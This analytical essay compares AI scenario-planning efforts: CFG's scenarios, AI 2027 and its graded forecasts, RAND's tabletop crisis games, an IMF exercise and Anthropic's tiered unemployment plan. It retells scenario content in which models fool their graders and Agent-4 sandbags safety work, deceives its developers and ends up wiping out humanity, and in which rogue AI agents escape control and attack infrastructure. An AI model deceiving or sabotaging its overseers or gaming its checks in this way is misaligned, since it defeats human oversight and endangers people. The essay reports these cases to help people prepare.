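- agents that can do routine office work
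- safeguards against misuse
- methods for keeping very capable AI aligned with its developers' goals
- the size of the US lead over China
- whether one developer is a year ahead of all the others
- whether Washington and Beijing have each launched a huge state-backed AI project

Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. In morphological analysis, planners list every combination and strike out the ones that make no sense. This method can handle many uncertainties at once, unlike a grid with two axes. The team judged pairs and triplets of answers instead of all 512 combinations. For instance, it struck out an arms race without automated AI research because it doubted that governments would make AI a security priority without such automation. It sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups.

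Some of these cuts affect what a reader can infer from the finished stories. The team removed worlds with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, and CFG says it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because harmless openness is unlikely. The stories in which open models cause trouble are therefore no evidence that they will. Another rule removed worlds without a treaty in which one developer was a year ahead of everybody while the best American developer was less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The team thought these two conditions contradicted each other, which is true if the front-runner is American. A Chinese front-runner would satisfy both, so the rule also removed a world in which China is far ahead.

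The team wrote each remaining future year by year. Stories that start the same way share the same text up to the event where they diverge. Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the plot. For example, the arms race originally led only to open conflict, but reviewers argued that the rival states might settle into a long stand-off, so the team added that as a second ending. The team considered giving probabilities but decided against it.

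| Scenario | Main development | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and stays useful but narrow | People adapt at leisure, or misused open models cause a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable AI agents | Agents drive growth at workers' expense, or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident slows development | Development continues under strict control, or competition undermines the pause |
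| Arms race | The US and China run rival state-backed projects | War follows an invasion of Taiwan, or the world stays divided into blocs |
| Take-off | Automated research leads to superintelligence | AI systems take control, or capability spreads among many developers and countries |

CFG's *The future of AI* sorts the five scenarios by whether automated research makes capabilities grow fast or progress stays gradual, and by whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the most advanced AI. RAND's 2025 set of post-AGI geopolitical worlds also uses how centralised AGI development is as one axis, but its other axis is who gains from it. That second axis suits a foreign ministry that wants to know where its country would stand. A regulator who needs to know how much time she has would get more from CFG's question about speed.

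### One training run, two endings

In the Plateau story, AI companies have used up most of the good text on the internet by 2026. They train their models on tasks that software can grade, but the models learn to fool the grader. Investors lose patience. Early in 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on a training run with five times the computing power used for any earlier public model.

In the first ending, the run achieves little. AI shares crash and start-ups fold, but cheap models keep spreading, and most people have time to get used to them. In the second, the run succeeds, rivals learn the method by hiring FrontierAI's researchers, and four months later another company releases an open model nearly as good. By December 2027 a group of researchers has removed its safeguards. Automated ransomware then hits shops, delivery networks and local councils. Governments had declined to restrict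 open models because public services relied on them, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet.

Governments have to decide what to do about open models before they know whether the training run will work. A ban would protect them in the second ending but leave them much worse off in the first. Better cyber defence is a robust policy because it is useful in both. Cybercrime rises even in the mild ending, where large companies and essential services have prepared for it.

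The Plateau has proved a poor forecast. It describes progress levelling off by late 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate. Progress could still level off later, but a government that relied on these dates would have lost time.

### Which conclusions hold in all five scenarios?

CFG draws five conclusions from the scenarios. AI may speed up its own development. Every scenario brings disruption. Current safeguards will come under growing pressure as models improve. Power may concentrate in the companies that control chips, data centres and models, which is a particular danger for Europe. Finally, openness and innovation need resilient institutions and good cyber defences.

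These points hold to different degrees. AI doesn't speed up its own development much in the Plateau, because the premise is that progress stalls. Concentrated power is the central problem in Big AI but less of one in the milder Plateau ending, where cheap local models are everywhere by 2029. The point about disruption is stronger because it holds even in the least dramatic story, where widespread use of existing AI would be enough to change how people work. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) similarly argues that if progress stopped today, institutions and labour markets would still need more than a decade to absorb what companies have already deployed.

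Building resilience comes closest to a robust policy, but it is still only a general aim. A minister would have to turn it into specific measures, such as emergency help for councils hit by ransomware, and test each one against all ten endings.

### How the AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027

AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises (discussion games in which players take roles and respond to a crisis) and collected comments from more than 100 people.

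AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores through 2025 and 2026. From 2027 onwards, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, so progress departs from those trends and the forecast becomes much less certain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought the advance they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

Kokotajlo had tried something similar in a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". He correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million, export controls on AI chips and models that reason step by step. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen, and expected the chip controls in 2024, two years after they actually came in. This is a good record, but it is one success, and forecasters are more likely to become known if they turn out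 to be right.

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research. Kokotajlo and his co-authors measure the speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | Stage reached | Multiplier |
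|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists OpenBrain's researchers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

The multiplier grows more slowly than the AI workforce because experiments still need computers, and OpenBrain doesn't have enough. In March 2027 the company runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best programmers at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times faster.

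Meanwhile, China has stolen Agent-2. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. Agent-4's work on some safety tasks improves when researchers add random noise to it, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception. A whistleblower tells the press, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, although the evidence is not conclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind.

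The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on and has superintelligence by December 2027. By mid-2030 the AI has wiped out humanity to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal that cites the Guardian. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain finds that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, and people stay in control.

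Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. They disagree with many of the decisions in the resulting slowdown ending and don't recommend it as a plan. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026, sets out a recommended path. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Larsen once worked, is more critical of the slowdown ending. It calls the race the only realistic path of the two and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". If that is right, planners can take a warning from the story but not a usable example of success.

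### A most likely year is not a deadline

Many people read the title as a date for AGI. Observer wrote of a "prophesied AGI moment" in 2027, and tportal asked in a headline whether the AI apocalypse had been postponed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had chosen 2027 because it was their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, were somewhat later. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. In a hypothetical forecast, 2027 might have a 15 per cent chance and every other year less, yet AGI could still be more likely than not to arrive after 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note explaining this in November 2025, seven months after publication.

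Other readers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, dismissed the whole scenario as fiction. In *daniel kokotaljo*, Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun about an exercise in which people wrote stories about the future. Some, like him, started from the present and gave events dates, which readers can check. Others described a day in 2035 with an AI husband.

### Checking the dates

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the story with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, it scored the actual pace of progress relative to the story's, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Overall, it estimated that progress in 2025 was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

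The forecast's accuracy varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software problems, the forecast had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. The gap between the leading American companies was at most two months, whereas the story has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead.

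The 65 per cent figure depends on several judgement calls. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so the group averaged by category to stop them dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The length of coding task that AI can manage grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown in the graph published with the story, but that graph contained an error. Measured against a typical run of the model the group had actually used in April 2025, it grew at 104 per cent of the predicted pace.

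If the whole story runs at 65 per cent speed, events set in January 2027 move to the end of 2027, because the 21 months between publication and January 2027 become about 32 (21 divided by 0.65). Events set at the end of 2027 move to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so its new dates for the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

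In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of reality's pace to about 70 to 90 per cent of the story's. In November Lifland and colleagues concluded that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic was right, AI was speeding up AI research as much as the story predicted for five months later. In February, this speedup had been one of the predictions furthest behind. Much of that low score came from a correction. A METR trial published after the story had found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, so the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI had helped in early 2025. Probably nobody measures the speedup well, since estimates of it could move from well behind the story to well ahead in nine months. Unfortunately, the story's events in 2027 depend on it more than on any other quantity.

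Predictions about revenue, test scores and computing power can be graded because somebody publishes the figures, or at least enough data to estimate them. Claims about an AI system's goals are much harder to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* says little about whether the scenario's predictions about those goals came true, and one reader objected that nobody can judge whether a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

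Nobody can grade the endings yet because they start from a decision in October 2027, and grading them may be impossible even after that date. If the race ending came true, no one would be alive to grade it. Each ending also depends on a company having a secretly hostile AI, a two-month lead and a government committee that makes a particular choice. If no company ever gets into that position, events will not refute either ending.

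### Why a detailed story is unlikely to come true

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₁₀ | A₁ … A₉) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

where the vertical bar means "given". The story seems plausible at every point and will still be wrong about nine times out of ten. At 90 per cent per step, the chance is 35 per cent, and for even odds each step has to be about 93 per cent likely. This conjunction problem doesn't depend on the steps being independent, since each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. Readers tend to make the opposite judgement, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did when they thought a diplomatic break likelier with an invasion than without one.

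The outcome itself can be more than 11 per cent likely, because its probability is the sum over all the routes that lead to it. OpenBrain might still build superintelligence if China failed to steal Agent-2, for example. Critics can also misuse the calculation to make any prediction look unlikely, by dividing it into enough small steps and giving each one a cautious 80 per cent. If the first five steps have happened, whatever caused them probably makes the sixth more likely too, so its probability should be higher than 80 per cent.

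A planner can use the same arithmetic to decide what to prepare first. A measure that is useful only if all ten steps occur will be needed 11 per cent of the time, while one that is useful once the third step has occurred will be needed 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), or more if other routes lead to the same point. Protecting AI models from theft, for example, is useful in many futures. Very few futures would require a protocol for a committee that has to choose between a hostile AI and a two-month lead, but the stakes in those are so high that the protocol may be worth writing anyway.

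In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through the details and offering specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular hypothesis is unlikely. The group tried to make the story as plausible as possible at its chosen level of detail.

### Gaps that a summary hides

A summary of AI 2027 might say that China steals an American model, which gives a reader little to dispute. The full story has to explain how the thieves get a file of about three terabytes out of a guarded data centre without being stopped. They take pieces of about 4 per cent from each of some 25 servers, slowly enough that the traffic doesn't stand out. A security engineer can dispute that account, and may decide to limit how much data can leave the building.

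The allies learn little until August 2027, when the White House gives Britain and a few others some information and limited access to Agent-3. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement counts only release outside the company as deployment, so OpenBrain doesn't have to share its best models, which it uses internally. A one-sentence amendment covering internal use could close this gap, if someone noticed it.

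In the spring of 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in English and start thinking in long strings of numbers that people can't read, which makes it much harder to catch Agent-4. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that the story would be importantly different and more optimistic if AI still reasons in mostly honest English when it automates research. Whether models' reasoning stays readable is therefore a useful signpost. A government could watch whether companies keep it readable, or require them to.

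In AI 2027, the US government draws up contingency plans in August 2027, a month before Agent-4 arrives. Officials plan how to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's competitors and attack Chinese ones. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes human control, and the only firm result is an emergency shutdown system. Even readers who doubt the scenario's dates can ask whether any real government has planned further than this.

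However, detail doesn't help with an assumption that holds throughout the story. OpenBrain's large lead over its American competitors shapes almost every decision in AI 2027, but by early 2026 the real companies were much closer together. The AI Futures Project responded with a second story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind. The error was easy to find because the first story was concrete, but exploring the alternative took a second scenario. Planners who work with a set of futures explore such alternatives from the start.

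### When people fight back

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks many stories about AI leave out the people it affects. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026), he criticised two accounts of slow catastrophe. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In the other, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI does more and more of the work of the economy, culture and the state, and institutions gradually stop serving people because they no longer depend on people.

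Jedlička objects that in both accounts each problem makes the others worse, and almost nothing pushes back. He describes several social mechanisms that could send events in another direction:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money.
- **Mobilisation.** Workers who lose their jobs may organise against AI, while those whose living depends on it defend it. The English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 are his best-known precedent.
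- **Lock-in.** Early choices can become very hard to undo. Britain settled the width of its railway tracks by an Act of Parliament in 1846.
- **Divergence between countries.** The EU, China and the US have different laws and welfare systems, so AI won't spread through them at the same speed or with the same effects.
- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people will grow close to AI companions and want to keep them. Others will feel that AI limits their freedom and resist it.

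Because of these mechanisms, he expects the future to branch repeatedly. He also separates two events that most writers treat as one. The technological singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI development accelerates beyond anything familiar. The social singularity is a sudden change in society caused by people expecting the technological one, and it could come first. If enough people believe that superintelligence is close, they might force governments to stop it, which would make the prediction false.

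The historical evidence supports only part of this. People have resisted disruptive machines, but the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička himself says their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues add that resistance might fail because a state with AI-run security forces could put down a revolt. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would succeed, and a list of mechanisms can't settle that. Jedlička accepts that a slow decline could continue for years before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He doesn't offer a procedure for building scenarios from his mechanisms.

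He doesn't direct the criticism at AI 2027, and thinks its US–Chinese arms race may be closer to reality. The public also plays a part in that story. By July 2027, 60 per cent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, and the outcry over the leaked memo pushes the government into joining the committee. But the public only forces a decision about Agent-4. A handful of officials and executives make that decision, and in the race ending the protests make no difference.

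CFG's original list of factors included public backlash, defined as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. The team dropped it from the final nine because it works through other factors, such as the chance of a treaty. Dropping it is reasonable if the aim is a short list of independent questions, but it removes the factor that voters and parties can influence most directly. Putting it back would double the number of combinations to 1,024 and require the team to consider futures in which public opposition stops AI progress even though the technology still works.

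## RAND's crisis games set after AGI

AI 2027 scripts how every official reacts to a crisis, whereas the players in a tabletop exercise make those decisions themselves, and the designers don't know beforehand what they will choose. RAND has built a research programme on such games. By October 2025 its researchers had run nine scenarios 52 times in total, for more than 1,400 player-hours, according to Rich Girven of RAND. At two hours a game, that is 13 or 14 players each time. RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of players in the hundreds.

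The crises vary widely. In one, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of that scenario with 119 participants. Most of RAND's reports on the games share that title, which is the name of its gaming platform.

### How a Day After game works

RAND used exercises called "The Day After ..." to study nuclear proliferation before adapting them to attacks on information systems, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) make the case for applying them to AGI in *Infinite Potential*, a report on a scenario named Robot Insurgency. They think AGI's effects are too large and uncertain for the US government to handle mainly by making policy in advance. In their view, policy will more likely develop through crises, so officials should at least have contingency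 plans ready.

A game needs 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. They often play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In other games, they draw on their own professional experience instead.

An expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. Apart from any changes the scenario specifies, the world is as it is today, including the laws and the weak points in computer networks. The players ask questions, agree on what they want to achieve, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a response. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction. The expert briefs the players again, they make another decision, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their first one.

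Some groups then ask what anyone could have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage. RAND calls this backcasting, although the players work backwards from a future they want to avoid rather than one they want.

Throughout the game, a notetaker records the questions the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they lacked, and the written response plans they wished they had. RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs and turn them into recommendations.

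### Robot Insurgency from briefing to recommendations

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

All four groups argued about who was responsible, because the responses they favoured for each possible culprit were incompatible. If China had done it, the players saw it as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped human control, Washington and Beijing would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks. Some players therefore suggested measures that made sense whoever was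 responsible: strengthening cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second turn, set a week later, the attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread around the world and taken over factories, and they don't communicate. The players wanted to strike back but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups wanted to work with China and wished that a back channel for this already existed. Two groups discussed the public's role and could not agree whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous.

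Every group wanted to switch off the riskiest machines and leave the rest running, but the players didn't know which machines were vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. Foreign companies might also have built many of the machines. This difficulty led Smith and colleagues to conclude that the government needs to know which of these machines are in use, have arrangements with the companies that make and run them, and perhaps require physical off switches. Players in the two groups that worked backwards from the crisis raised problems with the switches, including security, civil rights and the number of companies that would have to cooperate.

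Smith and colleagues also recommend a rapid way to analyse AI models and trace agents to their owners, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and rules of engagement for threats from autonomous AI. They present the list as what came up in these games, not as a complete set of priorities.

### The 2026 study of economic crises

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts, published in 2026, covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. Most games had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included former officials, AI policy specialists, think-tank staff, and business and civil-society leaders. Notetakers filled in a standard template. RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the findings, then reviewed the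 result for accuracy and completeness.

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers much faster than retraining, unemployment insurance or job programmes could respond. They also saw a funding problem, because if output grows while employment falls, income tax revenue shrinks just as more people need support.

A third worry, which came up repeatedly, was that a few companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight, influence elections and legislation, and concentrate wealth. RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate the most advanced AI themselves instead of relying on what the companies report, and write playbooks for dealing with dominant firms, with measures ranging from sharing information to intervening in an emergency. This will be difficult if governments also depend on those firms for help. In Robot Insurgency, many players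 noted that most people with the skills to analyse a rogue AI work in the private sector.

Players found no good answer to competition with China. Faster adoption of AI could worsen unrest at home, while slower adoption could cost the United States economic and geopolitical ground. An earlier game, Two Moonshots, helps to explain the deadlock. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the game, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have built it already and asks Washington for support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted to bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. The players' choices therefore depended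 on what they took AGI to be and how long they thought a lead would last, and none of them could check the company's claim.

For job losses, RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency fiscal tools in advance, to take effect when displacement passes a threshold. For example, a legislature could vote now for longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically, instead of negotiating a bill while claims rise. The drawback is that the legislature commits money before it knows how much it will need. It also has to choose the threshold, which Anthropic has tried to do in its tiered plan for job losses.

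RAND also wants governments to test shorter working weeks, a universal basic income, national service and more paid care work before a crisis leaves no time to deliberate. It recommends that countries coordinate taxes on AI, since companies could otherwise move their capital to wherever taxes are lowest.

### Do the reports count the same games twice?

RAND also published a report on games about losing control of AI. It covers 26 games too, and some of them are probably the same ones.

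| Subject of the report | Games | Period | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic crises | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society |
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Any game played in Europe or with a European scenario |

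Any Business and Civil Society game played between June 2025 and February 2026 could belong to both 26-game sets. The sets can't be identical, because the economic study doesn't include the other four loss-of-control scenarios. RAND's summaries don't give the number of shared games. The European set, from another RAND report, probably also shares games with the loss-of-control set, since the latter includes a European scenario, European Energy, and both periods end in February 2026.

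The reports are therefore best read as different selections from one pool of games. If two of them call for the same playbook, both may be drawing on what the same players said in the same session.

### The IMF exercise on falling tax revenue

In July 2026 the Czech news site iDNES.cz described an exercise at the International Monetary Fund in Washington. About 50 specialists in finance, technology and economics, from organisations including Google DeepMind, RAND and the US Federal Reserve, had split into six groups to discuss how AI might affect tax systems, public spending and growth.

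*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) is the organisers' own account of the exercise. The exercise took place on 11 December 2025, the second day of a workshop that Korinek helped to organise. The paper gives the number of participants as "around 50" in one place and as about 30 IMF staff and 15 outsiders in another. Tax was only one topic, alongside employment, migration, trade and financial stability. The IMF (2025) had announced a half-day, closed-door, invitation-only session.

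Each group of seven or eight people received one of two scenarios, both assuming that AI will be technically able to do most cognitive and physical tasks by the early 2030s. The organisers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies and knew that it was much faster than the median economic forecast. In the "baseline diffusion" scenario, regulation, job protection and infrastructure shortages slow adoption, and in 2027 investors begin to doubt the companies' promises. In "runaway diffusion", AI spreads almost unhindered, robots build more robots, and some firms have no employees. Nobody played a minister. Instead, the groups discussed what would happen if governments changed nothing, then how governments might respond.

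They expected falling employment and wages to shrink the income tax base, especially in the runaway scenario. Higher corporate taxes would make up only part of the loss, because capital can move abroad and countries compete to attract it. The problem would be worst for countries that mainly buy AI services from elsewhere. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that governments should tax economic rents (profits beyond what a competitive market would allow) and strengthen taxes on individuals' income from capital. They advise against blunt "robot taxes". They also want benefits that don't depend on past employment and that governments can expand quickly.

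These conclusions closely resemble RAND's but do not independently confirm them. RAND took part in the IMF exercise, and the IMF gave participants in its runaway scenario the premise that AI was displacing many jobs.

The results of economic models are less clear. Total wages don't fall even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, and Dynan and colleagues found that faster growth can reduce US federal debt even when some workers lose their jobs. The IMF's scenarios are harsher because robots can do physical work too. Half a day of discussion can identify how a government might lose revenue, but somebody still has to calculate whether it would lose any, and how much.

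### What can a government learn from a game?

Games are most useful for finding out what a government doesn't know or isn't allowed to do. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Societal Warfare scenario covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, in a campaign that escalates to attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide in time who was behind the campaign. They also saw that state and local officials might face it first, without clear communication with federal agencies. Officials can check afterwards whether such gaps are real by reading the law or calling the agencies involved.

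Games also expose conflicts between agencies. In Robot Insurgency, a defence secretary preparing for war in the Taiwan Strait would undermine a secretary of state who was asking Beijing for help. Each plan looks reasonable within its own department, so the conflict shows up only when the two secretaries discuss their plans together.

Other findings have much weaker support. According to RAND, players in Societal Warfare concluded that hostile propaganda worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. But these games didn't expose any members of the public to propaganda. The finding is the players' opinion about a population the designers invented, and testing it would require a survey or an experiment.

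A game also cannot show how likely a crisis is. All four runs of Robot Insurgency began with a cyberattack because the scenario begins with one, and any further runs would begin the same way. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. Players may still leave with an exaggerated sense of the danger, as readers of a detailed scenario often do.

A game also can't show whether a proposed tool would work. Smith and colleagues planned to give later players some of the capabilities that earlier players had requested, such as rapid attribution of an attack, to see how much they helped. This could show how a capability changes the discussion, but the designers would still decide how well it works in the game. Emergency unemployment payments need a different test, such as a trial run of the payment system with real claims data. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*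 (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combined five exercises with other evidence, from interviews and a literature review.

The choice of players affects the results too. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations and 17 were current or former officials. In the third game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND chose officials mainly for their work on AI or national security, and found more through recommendations from those it had already invited. People recruited this way probably take AI risks more seriously than the average official, and may know less about unemployment offices than the people who run them.

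Serving officials are harder to recruit, but they know which powers they have now and may be able to fix a gap the next week. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe Day After exercises they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks.

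RAND kept the games to two hours so that it could repeat them with many different groups. Divided evenly among ten to 16 players, two hours gives each between seven and a half and 12 minutes to speak, before subtracting time for briefings. That is enough time to notice that a plan is missing but not to write one, which may be why so many of the recommendations are to develop a playbook.

The use of an AI tool to synthesise the 26 economic games adds another uncertainty. RAND reviewed the output for completeness, but a summary of 26 discussions can easily miss a point that only one player made, and such a point can matter more than the common ones. In Robot Insurgency, for example, all four groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies and allies, but only one pointed out that the rogue agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks this would require.

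## Anthropic's tiered plan for job losses

Players in RAND's games repeatedly wished for a playbook, and RAND recommended that legislatures authorise emergency support in advance and tie it to a threshold. Anthropic has drafted a plan of this kind for job losses, which uses the US unemployment rate as its main trigger. The plan is a good example of contingency planning, and most of its difficulties come from the trigger.

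### From nine ideas to three tiers

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) sorts nine policy ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy experts, by how badly AI might disrupt work. Four suit nearly every scenario: grants to employers who train staff, tax rules that favour retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centres and power lines. For moderate disruption, it lists special assistance for workers displaced by automation, and taxes on computing power or AI-generated output. For fast and severe disruption, it lists national funds with stakes in AI, value-added tax, and a low tax on business wealth.

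The plan had no triggers, so it was not yet a contingency plan. The middle group of policies was meant for a time when large parts of the workforce suffer measurable wage declines and job losses, and two officials could easily disagree about whether that was happening. Anthropic also said the ideas were not necessarily its own positions. Faster permits would help the company build data centres. Taxes on AI output would cut its revenue, but it thought such taxes deserved serious study.

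In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework that groups its recommendations into tiers, each with a level of unemployment. The recommendations assume AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year, so the plan mostly covers the period before AGI. Only the last tier deals with an economy in which most people might not earn a living from work.

### What each tier contains

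Anthropic wants three things in place whatever happens. Statistical agencies would get more money and regular reports from AI companies and employers. A small government unit would track AI's spread through the economy and flag signs that a response is needed. States would modernise their unemployment insurance systems, many of which could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic.

| Tier | Condition | Main measures | Who has to act | Source of money |
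|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% unemployment, with many people changing jobs | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, easier licensing, tax credits for firms that keep staff | Congress, states, employers | Federal budget, possibly shares in AI companies |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people without benefits, rules on the pace of displacement | Congress, state unemployment offices, regulators | Mainly government borrowing |
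| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new ways to share wealth, more public jobs in care and teaching | Congress | New taxes, not yet chosen |

Anthropic thinks the Tier 1 measures make sense now, so the tier's 5 per cent figure describes a situation and isn't really a trigger. The capital accounts have to start early because they need years to grow. The federal government already opens accounts for newborns, and Anthropic would extend them to young adults and to workers in exposed occupations, then to everyone of working age. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon.

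Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence for the other Tier 1 measures is uneven. Wage insurance has worked well in the United States but less well in Canada and Germany. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, while short courses tied to particular employers have raised incomes. Tax credits for keeping staff can save jobs during a shock but can also keep weak firms in business.

In Tier 2, the priority is longer unemployment insurance. People whose benefits have run out and new graduates who can't find a first job would get monthly payments, with more for those who move into occupations that are short of staff. Anthropic would also support regulation to make firms displace workers more slowly, provided it applies to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

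Anthropic is least certain about Tier 3 and says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for it. Benefits in this tier would move towards a common minimum, because it becomes hard to justify paying people in proportion to a salary they earned years ago. Anthropic lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, and ways to share the proceeds, including basic income and public investment funds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Pledges $200 Million to Research AI's Impact* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

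So far the company has promised much smaller sums. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announces $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme. The $350 million total is half the $700 million a year that one proposal on the 2025 list suggested as a starting budget for helping workers displaced by automation.

The condition for Tier 3 is also vague. Anthropic writes of unemployment levels "never before sustained", which could refer to either the US peak of 14.8 per cent in April 2020 or the peak of roughly 25 per cent in 1933. The difference is about 17 million people at the current size of the labour force.

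### Does each tier buy time?

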